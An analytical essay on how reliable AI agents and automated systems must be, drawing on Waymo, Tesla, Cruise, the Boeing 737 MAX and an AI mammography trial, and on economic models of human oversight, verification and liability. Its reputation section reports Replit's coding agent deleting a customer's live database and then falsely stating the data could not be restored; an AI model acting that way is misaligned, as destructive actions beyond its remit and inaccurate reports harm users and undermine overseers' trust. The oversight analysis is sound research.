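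Regulators have greatly increased the consequences of failure. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists 13 occasions in April and May 2026 when Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. Seven happened in the San Francisco area on one day, when the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognize the zone. Waymo suspended freeway driving and updated 3,871 vehicles. The company had been expanding faster as Tesla and Amazon's Zoox increased their efforts, according to Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026).

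The update didn't fully solve the problem. After three cars entered another closed section, California banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered the service, including those outside California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

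The closed-lane incidents hurt nobody, so they don't appear in the injury statistics and would have cost Waymo little in liability. They were failures of robustness, because the cars handled ordinary roads well but unusual ones badly. Since all the cars ran similar software, several made the same mistake within hours. Fixes for such rare conditions are also hard to verify. NHTSA is investigating Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, and most of the violations happened after an update Waymo had said would prevent them, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

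### Tesla, which kept the driver

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the owner must watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla can therefore sell the system at a level of reliability that would be unacceptable in a driverless taxi. The owner supervises it without pay and takes much of the legal responsibility.

Crash figures for a driver-assistance system describe the driver and the software together. Tesla advertises that cars using its system have about one-ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. Motorhead (2026), a blogger critical of the company, disputes this in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counting 950 crashes with airbag deployments among Teslas using driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026 and arguing that crashes have grown faster than miles. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports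 236 driver-assistance crashes in July, four of them fatal. These counts don't give a crash rate, since Tesla's customers also drive more assisted miles each year. Even a good crash rate wouldn't show how often the driver prevented a crash, which anyone deciding whether to remove the driver needs to know.

Keeping a person in charge doesn't always protect the seller. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages.

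Tesla is now removing drivers as well. In September 2026 its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, began carrying passengers in Austin, and NHTSA said it was evaluating the launch (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*). Tesla's public record without supervision is short. It had counted 380,000 unsupervised miles by July, and an average human driver would have roughly a 24 percent chance of driving that far without an injury crash.

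### Cruise, which closed

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, removed the drivers from its cars and then lost its permission to operate. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, which is usually the safe response to a crash. This dragged her about 20 feet and made her injuries worse.

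California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly on the grounds that the company had withheld footage of the dragging. A law firm Cruise hired found that employees had tried to play the full video to officials but had often failed to point out the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators. Cruise also admitted to filing a false report with NHTSA.

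Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, but losing its permits and the trust of regulators cost it far more. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was probably not the only reason for the decision.

Cruise's overall reliability remains unknown. IIHS identified 50 of Cruise's crashes as police-reportable, but it had mileage only for Waymo, so it could not calculate Cruise's crash rate. A regulator without mileage data can judge a company only by its individual failures and by how honestly it reports them.

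### Airliners and the nine nines

Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies to each way that an aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe, such as the loss of all flight controls. It doesn't apply to the aircraft as a whole. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart explains where the number came from. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do at least as well, and assumed that each design had about 100 possible catastrophic failures:

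$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100}=10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}$$

The permitted failure rate for airliners depends on severity. A "major" failure, which adds significantly to the crew's workload, may happen at most once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. The break-even formula likewise requires more nines for costlier failures.

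Since testing alone can't prove such a low rate, manufacturers combine parts whose failure rates they can measure. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Independence is hard to establish for software, so regulators accept evidence about how carefully the manufacturer specified, wrote and tested the code, and require the most evidence for code that could cause a catastrophe.

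Accident investigation then corrects the estimates. Flight recorders preserve a record of what happened, and international rules direct investigators to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame. When investigators find a dangerous fault, regulators can order every airline to fix it. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. That is 6.8 nines per flight for accidents from all causes, including pilot error and weather.

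Even at this level, automation has removed navigators and flight engineers from airliners, but not pilots. A US presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots could fly new jets safely without an engineer, and airlines saved a salary on each flight. The bank UBS estimated in 2017 that flying without pilots could save the industry $35 billion a year, but only 17 percent of the people it surveyed said they would board such a plane. A 2025 study for the European regulator concluded that flying with one pilot at the controls during cruise could not yet be shown to be as safe as flying with two.

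#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows how a company can meet a strict target on paper by underrating a failure. Boeing was competing with Airbus's A320neo and wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if regulators required that training, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee.

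Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically when a sensor indicated it was too high. Engineers rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", partly because they assumed pilots would recognize it and respond within four seconds. A "catastrophic" rating would have required four more nines and ruled out reliance on a single sensor. In Boeing's own simulator tests, one pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't report this to the FAA, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

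Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. Regulators grounded the MAX only after the second crash.

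The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months in the United States, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than the $1 million at stake on each of Southwest's planes. Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid the crashes, but during development the savings were certain and immediate, while a failure looked improbable. Commercial pressure affected Boeing's estimate of the risk, so a cost-benefit calculation using that estimate would not have prevented the accidents.

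### Mammography, where one reader stayed

In Swedish breast-cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial of about 106,000 women, researchers randomly assigned half to this procedure. For the other half, AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and did not produce more false alarms. In interim results, radiologists made 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (46,345 compared with 83,231).

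The share of cancers missed fell from 26.2 to 19.5 percent, an improvement of 0.13 of a nine. Neither group reached one nine by this measure. The choice of denominator matters a great deal because fewer than 1 percent of the women had cancer. A program that declared every woman healthy would have been right about 99.2 percent of the time, which is two nines, but would have missed every cancer.

Most of the improvement in the detection rate came from finding more cancers at screening. The researchers counted a cancer as missed if doctors diagnosed it between screenings. The AI group had 82 such cancers and the other group 93, a 12 percent difference that could be due to chance. Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. If screening had found only 262 cancers in the AI group, with the same 82 missed, the detection rate would have been 76.2 percent. Some of the extra cancers may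 have been growing so slowly that they would not have caused symptoms before the next screening, and a few might never have done harm. Longer follow-up could show how many of the women benefited.

Hospitals could save the second reader's time because AI sorted cases by risk well enough. The trial gives no evidence that they could also remove the last reader, and the remaining 46,345 readings are more than half of the original work. Public and charitable money paid for the trial, and the health service gained the radiologists' time. Patients didn't pay extra for the improvement, and neither lawsuits nor a regulator's target produced it.

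### What carries over to AI agents

All three fields reduced the role of people gradually. Waymo moved them from the car to a remote center, airlines kept two pilots after dropping the flight engineer, and the Swedish clinics kept one reader for most mammograms. A firm that has two people check an agent's work could likewise remove one before considering removing the other, and keep both for the riskiest cases.

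The evidence is harder to collect for an agent because its work is more varied. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in one quarter, all doing much the same task. Suppose an office agent completes 100,000 tasks in a quarter, divided equally among 500 kinds. It does each kind only 200 times, so even a perfect record would prove no more than 98.5 percent reliability on any one kind. Waymo can also withdraw from freeways and carry on elsewhere. A firm can set similar limits on an agent, for instance by blocking refunds above $100, but an incoming email can contain almost any request, and the firm may not know which requests the agent is likely to get wrong.

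Errors by agents are also easier to miss. A car crash leaves damage, and often a police report and an insurance claim. Cancers that screening missed appeared in medical records within about two years, so the Swedish researchers could count them. But no one may ever notice a wrong entry in a customer database. If people notice only one failure in ten, an agent that is 99 percent reliable will appear to be 99.9 percent reliable, and its owner may stop checking its work too early.

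Even for cars, records kept by outsiders can be essential. Cameras on school buses in Austin recorded Waymo cars illegally passing the buses. No one was hurt, so crash reports alone would not have revealed the problem. Firms could similarly record an agent's near misses, such as a deletion that a permission setting blocked.

Licensing is the largest difference. Waymo needs permits that California can restrict within days, and an airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator certifies it. In most office work, a firm can put an agent in charge of a task without outside approval and change the underlying model the next day. The agent's users therefore have to do much of what regulators do in the other fields, usually with less information about how the system works.

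A license would not be enough if it relied on the developer's own account of the risks, as the 737 MAX's certification did. For an agent, the closest equivalent to that account is the decision about which actions count as easy to undo. If a firm wrongly classes deleting a customer's records as reversible, it may let the agent delete them unattended at two nines of reliability, when the cost of a failure calls for four or five.

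## What happens to human oversight when failures become rare

A reviewer who checks 200 of an agent's outputs each day encounters 20 errors a day at 90 percent reliability, two at 99 percent and about one a week at 99.9 percent. The reviewer's work hardly changes, because they still have to read each output to find out whether it is right.

If a check costs $1 of the reviewer's time and catching an error saves $100, the average check is worth $10 at one nine, $1 at two and 10 cents at three. Eventually it pays to drop the check, as in the five-step example. But some firms keep the reviewer because a regulator requires it or one failure could be ruinous. These firms can see that the reviewer approved an output, but not how carefully the reviewer read it.

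### Paying people to stay alert

In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* (2026). Yin, Su and Li generalize the model in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

A worker chooses how much effort e to put into checking each output, from 0 to 1. The firm can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus R for each output that turns out to be correct. In a simple version, effort e catches a share e of the agent's errors and costs the worker e² dollars. If the agent's reliability is p, the worker's expected payoff per output is

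$$R\,[1-(1-p)(1-e)]-e^2$$

and the worker does best by choosing

$$e=\frac{R(1-p)}{2}$$

up to the maximum of 1. Full effort therefore takes a bonus of $20 per output at 90 percent reliability, $200 at 99 percent and $2,000 at 99.9 percent, although the effort itself costs the worker only $1. Most of the bonus doesn't reward checking at all. At 99.9 percent, a worker who approves everything unread still collects it on 999 outputs in 1,000.

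Paying for accuracy on a random sample doesn't solve the problem, because an unread output in the sample is as likely to be right as any other. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule based only on accuracy, the required pay grows without limit as errors disappear, but it may grow slowly. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the minimum pay they derive for more elaborate rules rises by a fixed amount with each extra nine, rather than growing tenfold.

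The model assumes that workers care only about money and effort, so professional pride and the fear of dismissal have no effect. It also assumes that workers know how often the AI fails but not which outputs are suspect. The results depend heavily on a third assumption, that pay can never be negative. Without it, a firm in the simple version could pay slightly more than $1 per output and fine the worker $2,000 for each missed error, and the worker would check just as carefully. Few employees would accept such a contract, though a doctor who can be sued for malpractice faces something similar.

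### Why a firm might prefer a less reliable agent

Knowledge at Wharton lists three responses that can be rational for a firm: delay or limit its use of AI, run the AI without oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The simple model can produce even the last, which is the most surprising. The table shows the firm's cost per output, including bonuses and failures, if an uncaught failure costs $5,000.

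| Reliability | Full checking | No checking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $20 | $500 |
| 99% | $200 | $50 |
| 99.9% | $2,000 | $5 |

With the first agent, the firm pays $20 and checks everything. With the second, its cheapest option is no checking, which costs $50; partial checking would cost more. The second nine therefore makes the firm worse off even if the upgrade is free, so the firm should keep the older agent until one with three nines is available.

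Athey, Bryan and Gans reach a similar conclusion in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, using a model in which the firm also decides who has the final say. A firm that needs human effort is more likely to let the person decide and to invest less in the AI's reliability, and it may choose a biased AI. In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, Athey explains that people try harder when they would dislike what happens if they don't pay attention.

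Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI judged résumés less accurately than recruiters with a weaker one. The recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. A firm would also want to know how well the better AI would have done alone, since the firm could drop the recruiters instead of switching to the weaker AI.

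### What people do when errors are rare

Even a reviewer who wants to find every error may miss rare ones. Bainbridge examined this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could keep watching a display for only about half an hour when little happened on it. She also wrote that operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring a log doesn't fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

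An agent's report is easier to review in one respect than the signals in vigilance experiments, which soon disappear. The report stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that medical images do. Experiments in which people search still images for rare targets are therefore a closer comparison. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 percent quadrupled the miss rate. Professional radiologists and airport screeners also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10 or 50 percent of searches, and attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention.

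Reviewers may also rely too heavily on the AI's output and discount information that contradicts it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

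Training doesn't reliably prevent people from relying too much on AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others.

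The largest of these experiments suggests that people's ability to catch an AI's errors depends heavily on the type of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as mistyped digits and 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors.

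Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and found no effect on how well people checked the rest. That is evidence against reviewers relaxing quickly, but it doesn't show how they behave after months of correct output. In all three experiments, the AI was wrong in 30 to 57 percent of the cases used to measure people's performance, so none of them tested a reviewer who meets one error a week. The search experiments suggest that such a reviewer would do worse, but their participants weren't checking AI output.

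#### Corrections that make things worse

Reviewers can also trust the AI too little. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists in which the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them. Radiologists who could see its predictions did no better on average than those who couldn't, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight.

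Reviewers sometimes introduce errors into correct outputs, and these mistakes matter more with each extra nine of reliability. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 percent of errors but wrongly changes 0.2 percent of correct outputs. In 10,000 outputs at 99 percent reliability, the reviewer removes 60 errors and adds about 20. At 99.9 percent, the reviewer removes 6 and still adds about 20, so the firm would have fewer errors without the review.

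#### Fading skills

Bainbridge pointed out that people lose skills they don't use, so the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training their operators. *The Institutional Window* (2026) expresses this as the minimum share of cases that people must work on themselves to maintain their skill:

$$h_{\min}=\frac{\gamma}{\varphi(1-p)+\gamma}$$

where φ is how fast they learn from cases the AI gets wrong and γ is how fast unused skill fades. If φ is 100 times γ, people must do 9 percent of cases themselves when the AI is 90 percent reliable, 50 percent when it is 99 percent reliable, and 91 percent when it is 99.9 percent reliable. The formula counts only the AI's failures as learning opportunities. That seems too pessimistic for work such as reading scans, where ordinary cases also provide practice.

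### Which remedies have evidence

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in the agent's output and paying workers for each one they catch. The reward then depends on how many errors the firm plants, not on how many the agent makes. In the simple model, planting errors in 5 percent of outputs and paying $40 for each catch produces full effort for $2 per output, regardless of how reliable the agent is. The paper tests the idea only with simulated workers who behave as the model assumes.

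Evidence from real people is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them work in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen. Money may not help much either. Beck and colleagues found that a bonus had no consistent effect, though it was only 75 pence and went only to the most accurate tenth of participants.

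Planted errors are still a good way to measure oversight. If a firm planted 10 a day, or about 200 a month, and its reviewer caught 160, the true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 74 and 85 percent. The firm should tell reviewers about the practice, since Bainbridge warned that people stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often. It must also remove any planted errors that reviewers miss.

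Random audits measure the agent's reliability but prevent few failures. If a second person carefully rechecks 10 of the 200 daily outputs, the audit can stop at most 5 percent of failures. If the agent is 99.9 percent reliable, the audit finds an error about once every 100 working days, so the firm could take months to notice that the agent had gotten worse.

Errors can become less rare for the reviewer if the agent escalates only the outputs it is least sure of. Suppose an agent is 99.9 percent reliable and escalates 10 of its 200 daily outputs, and that those 10 contain, on average, four-fifths of its failures. Errors then appear in 1.6 percent of the outputs the reviewer reads instead of 0.1 percent, and the reviewer has a twentieth as much to read. This remedy has the strongest evidence. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI chose which scans needed a second reader, and detection improved.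 But a radiologist still read every scan in that trial, and most of the agents Rabanser and colleagues tested were poor at recognizing their own failures.

Automated monitors don't get bored, and Bainbridge concluded that only automatic alarms could watch for unlikely faults. But she also asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. A person who relies on an AI checker may also miss failures that neither the checker nor the agent can detect.

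### When an extra nine reduces harm

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited time between doing each project well and doing more projects. In the model, better AI improves the combined result of human and AI work as long as workers judge the AI accurately. If they overrate it, they may cut their effort so much that a better system produces worse results. Improvements still help when workers underrate the AI, but more slowly.

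A simple calculation shows how large the loss of oversight has to be. If an agent does N tasks and reviewers catch a share d of its failures, the number of uncaught failures is

$$N(1-p)(1-d)$$

An extra nine cuts failures tenfold. If all failures are equally harmful, weaker oversight can outweigh that gain only if the share of failures that reviewers miss rises more than tenfold. This is possible only if reviewers previously missed less than 10 percent of failures. If they already missed 20 percent, the share could rise at most fivefold.

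An extra nine can backfire much more easily if it removes only minor failures. Suppose an agent with two nines makes 95 minor failures and 5 severe ones in 10,000 tasks. An uncaught minor failure costs $100, and an uncaught severe one costs $10,000. Reviewers catch 80 percent of each kind. After the agent gains a third nine, they become less attentive and catch only 30 percent.

| Agent | Minor failures | Severe failures | Share caught | Uncaught failures | Total harm |
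|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% reliable | 95 | 5 | 80% | 20 | $11,900 |
| 99.9%, both kinds cut tenfold | 9.5 | 0.5 | 30% | 7 | $4,165 |
| 99.9%, only minor failures cut | 5 | 5 | 30% | 7 | $35,350 |

In the first case, the extra nine cuts the harm by about two-thirds. The harm would be only $5,950 even if the reviewers stopped checking. In the second case, the harm triples, although uncaught failures fall from 20 to 7. The agent has as many severe failures as before, but the reviewers miss 3.5 of them on average instead of 1.

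To avoid that increase, reviewers would have to keep catching about 77 percent of failures even with a tenth as many to find. A firm could test this by planting realistic severe errors, such as a deleted account. Planting typing mistakes would be a poor test because reviewers could catch most of them and still miss a severe error.

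## Who bears the cost of rare, severe failures

Two agents can have the same success rate and very different expected losses. Suppose a steady agent and a risky agent each complete 99.9 percent of their tasks. The steady agent's failures always cost $100. The risky agent's failures usually cost $100 too, but one in a thousand costs $10 million. The expected loss per task is 10 cents for the steady agent, and for the risky one it is

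$$0.001\times(0.999\times 100+0.001\times 10{,}000{,}000)\approx 10.10 \text{ dollars}$$

About 99 percent of that loss comes from a failure that happens once in a million tasks. A firm that runs 200 tasks a day would have one about every 14 years, and has a 93 percent chance of avoiding one in any given year. Until it happens, the two agents' records look alike. Ruling out a failure rate that high with 95 percent confidence would take 3 million test tasks without such a failure, or 41 years at 200 a day.

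If 1,000 such firms use the risky agent, a severe failure occurs at one of them every five days on average. The agent's seller could therefore learn of the danger long before most of its customers do, if customers report their failures. All these figures apply only if nobody is trying to cause a severe failure.

### What limited liability leaves out

A firm can't lose more than it owns. If a firm with $1 million uses the risky agent, it will treat a $10 million failure as a $1 million one, and the expected loss it counts will fall from $10.10 to $1.10 per task. The other $9 falls on people the firm can't compensate.

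Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who faces a possible liability of $100,000 and treats it as $30,000. He shows that such people take too little care and do too much of the risky activity. Suppose the firm earns $5 per task before losses from failures. It expects to keep $3.90 after its own losses, so it runs the risky agent, although society as a whole loses $5.10 per task.

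By the same reasoning, the firm pays for another nine only if that nine saves the firm itself more than it costs. Suppose the firm does 100,000 tasks a year, so it can expect a severe failure every ten years, and each tenfold cut in severe failures costs $50,000 a year.

| Cut in severe failures | Yearly saving for everyone, including the firm | Yearly saving for the firm alone |
|---|---|---|
| First tenfold cut | $900,000 | $90,000 |
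| Second tenfold cut | $90,000 | $9,000 |
| Third tenfold cut | $9,000 | $900 |

Two cuts in risk are worth their cost, but the firm pays for only one. The remaining risk costs $100,000 a year on average, and other people bear $90,000 of that. If every nine costs the same, a firm that bears a tenth of the harm stops about one nine too early, and a firm that bears a hundredth stops about two nines too early.

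A rich firm can also stop improving reliability too early if it never has to pay for the harm its agent causes. The victims may not know which company's agent caused their loss, or each may have lost too little to sue. Harm to people other than the agent's developer, user or customer is an external cost, which the firm ignores when deciding how much to spend on reliability.

A firm's incentive to be careful also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell shows that negligence gives firms with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, because taking enough care removes their liability. If the law required both tenfold cuts in the example, the firm would make them once it had $5 million in assets, compared with about $5.6 million under strict liability. But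 under negligence, courts must decide how much care is enough, which is difficult for a technology that changes every few months.

### When it pays to skip verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this problem will grow as agents improve. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on people:

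$$c_H = w\,\frac{t}{S}$$

Here w is an expert reviewer's wage, t is the time before an error becomes apparent, and S is the reviewer's experience. A compiler can reveal a coding error in milliseconds, but it may take years to find out that an investment was bad.

A firm automates a task when an agent costs less than a person, and verifies the result when c_H is below its verification budget, B. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into what the authors call the "Runaway Risk Zone". They measure the resulting problem as

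$$X = (1-\tau)(1-s)L$$

where L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share that people verify, and τ, between 0 and 1, is how closely the agents follow human intentions. Suppose agents do 1 million tasks, people can verify 500,000, and τ is 0.98. X is then 10,000. If agents do 10 million tasks and people can still verify only 500,000, X rises to 190,000. The work has grown tenfold and the problem 19-fold, although the agents are no worse.

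Firms may let this happen because skipping verification is in their interest. Suppose a check that catches every failure costs $5 per task. For the steady agent, it would save only 10 cents, so it isn't worth buying. For the risky agent, it would save $10.10 in total, but a firm with $1 million would save only $1.10 of its own money, so it skips the check. Catalini and colleagues want governments to make firms bear more of the harm, through liability or compulsory insurance, which would make them willing to spend more on verification.

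They also expect reviewers to become scarcer, because people learn to spot errors by doing the routine work that agents are taking over. The paper cites a study that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. According to the formula, halving reviewers' experience at the same wage would double the cost of verification.

However, an extension of the model gives the opposite result if experts' pay rises more than in proportion to their experience, which the paper suggests is often the case. The most experienced reviewers then cost more per verified task, so losing some experience would make verification cheaper. The direction of the effect depends on how pay and skill change together, which the paper doesn't measure.

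#### Whether verification has to take human time

The argument depends on verification remaining limited by human time. In the model, this is partly true by definition, because any check a machine can do, such as running a test on code, counts as execution. People are left with the checks machines can't yet do, and nobody has measured how much work that is or whether it is growing.

Some of it is clearly shrinking. The paper points out that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, as with mathematical proofs, and that better records of what agents do can shorten the wait for errors to appear. It gives less reason for optimism about using one AI system to check another. Its model multiplies the rate at which agents drift from human intentions by a penalty for shared blind spots. The paper assumes this penalty is much greater than 1 but does not estimate it. The evidence on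 shared errors is mixed, and a recent comparison of leading models found less overlap than older studies did.

A small calculation shows why it matters which errors the checker misses. Suppose an AI checker costs 10 cents per task.

| What the AI checker catches | Total expected loss, risky agent | Saving for a firm with $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10.10 | – |
| 80% of all failures | $2.02 | $0.88 |
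| 80% of $100 failures, no severe ones | $10.02 | $0.08 |

A checker that catches severe failures is cheap enough for the firm to buy voluntarily, even though a $5 human check is not. A checker that misses severe failures leaves nearly all of the danger in place, even if it has almost the same overall record of catching four failures in five. The assumption about human time therefore seems too strong for work where independent or automatic checks exist, and more plausible where severe errors take years to appear.

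Firms can also reduce the harm an agent could do by keeping backups, limiting its permissions or capping its spending. These measures take some human time to set up, but unlike the time spent checking each action, that time doesn't grow with every task.

### How failures come back to the seller

The opposing argument is that severe failures are already expensive for the companies that sell or use agents. They lose customers, pay damages and may face higher insurance premiums. General Motors and Boeing both lost billions of dollars after fatal or serious failures.

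#### Reputation

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to a customer, the software investor Jason Lemkin. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive quickly apologized in public and announced that the company would automatically separate customers' test databases from their live ones.

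That change makes the same mistake much less harmful, whether or not the agent makes it less often. Severity also depends heavily on an agent's surroundings. Lemkin had a working backup and lost only some time, but the same command could have destroyed a business without one.

Reputation worked here because the victim was a customer, knew which product had failed and had a large audience. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes from a review of economic research that markets generally deter harm to customers better than harm to third parties. Customers can pay less for a dangerous product or stop buying it, but a stranger harmed by somebody else's agent can do neither because they weren't buying it in the first place. Even customers may be unable to judge a product's safety before something goes wrong.

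*Operational Agency* (2026) observes that large technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures to win customers' trust. This gives them more reason to invest in safety that buyers can see than to prevent a failure that happens once in a million tasks, because a careless rival will usually appear to have just as good a record.

#### Courts and contracts

Some companies have had to pay for their chatbots' mistakes. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, because its chatbot had misled a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it gives the airline only a weak incentive to prevent wrong answers if few people sue. If one misled customer in 100 brings a claim of that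 size, each wrong answer costs the airline about C$8 on average.

Mark Walters, an American radio host, had less success suing OpenAI as a third party. He sued for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false answer accusing him of embezzlement, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist hadn't believed the answer, and Walters had suffered no financial loss, so the ruling doesn't show how courts would treat an agent that seriously harmed a third party.

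Contracts can shift losses to customers as well as to sellers. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) reports that companies selling AI legal services often limit their liability in their terms of service. Many of these companies are young and have little money, so even a customer who wins in court may not recover the full loss. The paper concludes that these companies probably don't take full account of the harm they could do to users.

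Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much themselves. Limited assets would therefore rarely weaken the largest AI companies' incentives to invest in safety, though competition or overconfidence could still lead them to underinvest. A small firm that builds an agent on one of their models may have almost no assets to lose, which makes it very important whether an injured person can also sue the model's developer.

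### Insurance for AI agents

Insurance can make a small firm take into account losses larger than its assets. Suppose the law requires the firm with $1 million to buy $10 million of cover, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. The yearly premium is $1 million at first, $100,000 after one tenfold cut in severe failures and $10,000 after two. The firm saves $900,000 a year from the first cut and another $90,000 from the second, so it now pays for both.

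This works only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. If the premium doesn't depend on the firm's care, an insured firm has no financial reason to make either cut, and Shavell notes that insurance can then make risks worse. Insurers need information they can check, such as records of an agent's actions and a list of past failures. *Operational Agency* compares this with cyber insurance, where insurers came to require particular security measures and reward them with lower premiums.

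Firms with few assets also have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. For the firm with $1 million, nine-tenths of the premium for severe failures would cover losses it would otherwise leave to the victims. The law could require firms to buy liability insurance or to hold a minimum level of assets. But Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that either requirement can keep out firms whose work would be worth the risk.

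#### Insurers are excluding AI

Until recently, ordinary business insurance probably covered many AI errors, even though the policies didn't mention AI. In December 2025, Trout reported that insurance brokers expected existing policies to cover most AI failures seen so far. An errors-and-omissions policy, which covers faulty professional work, might pay if a developer's agent put a bug in a customer's code. General liability insurance might pay if a product containing an agent injured someone. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company didn't fund the research.

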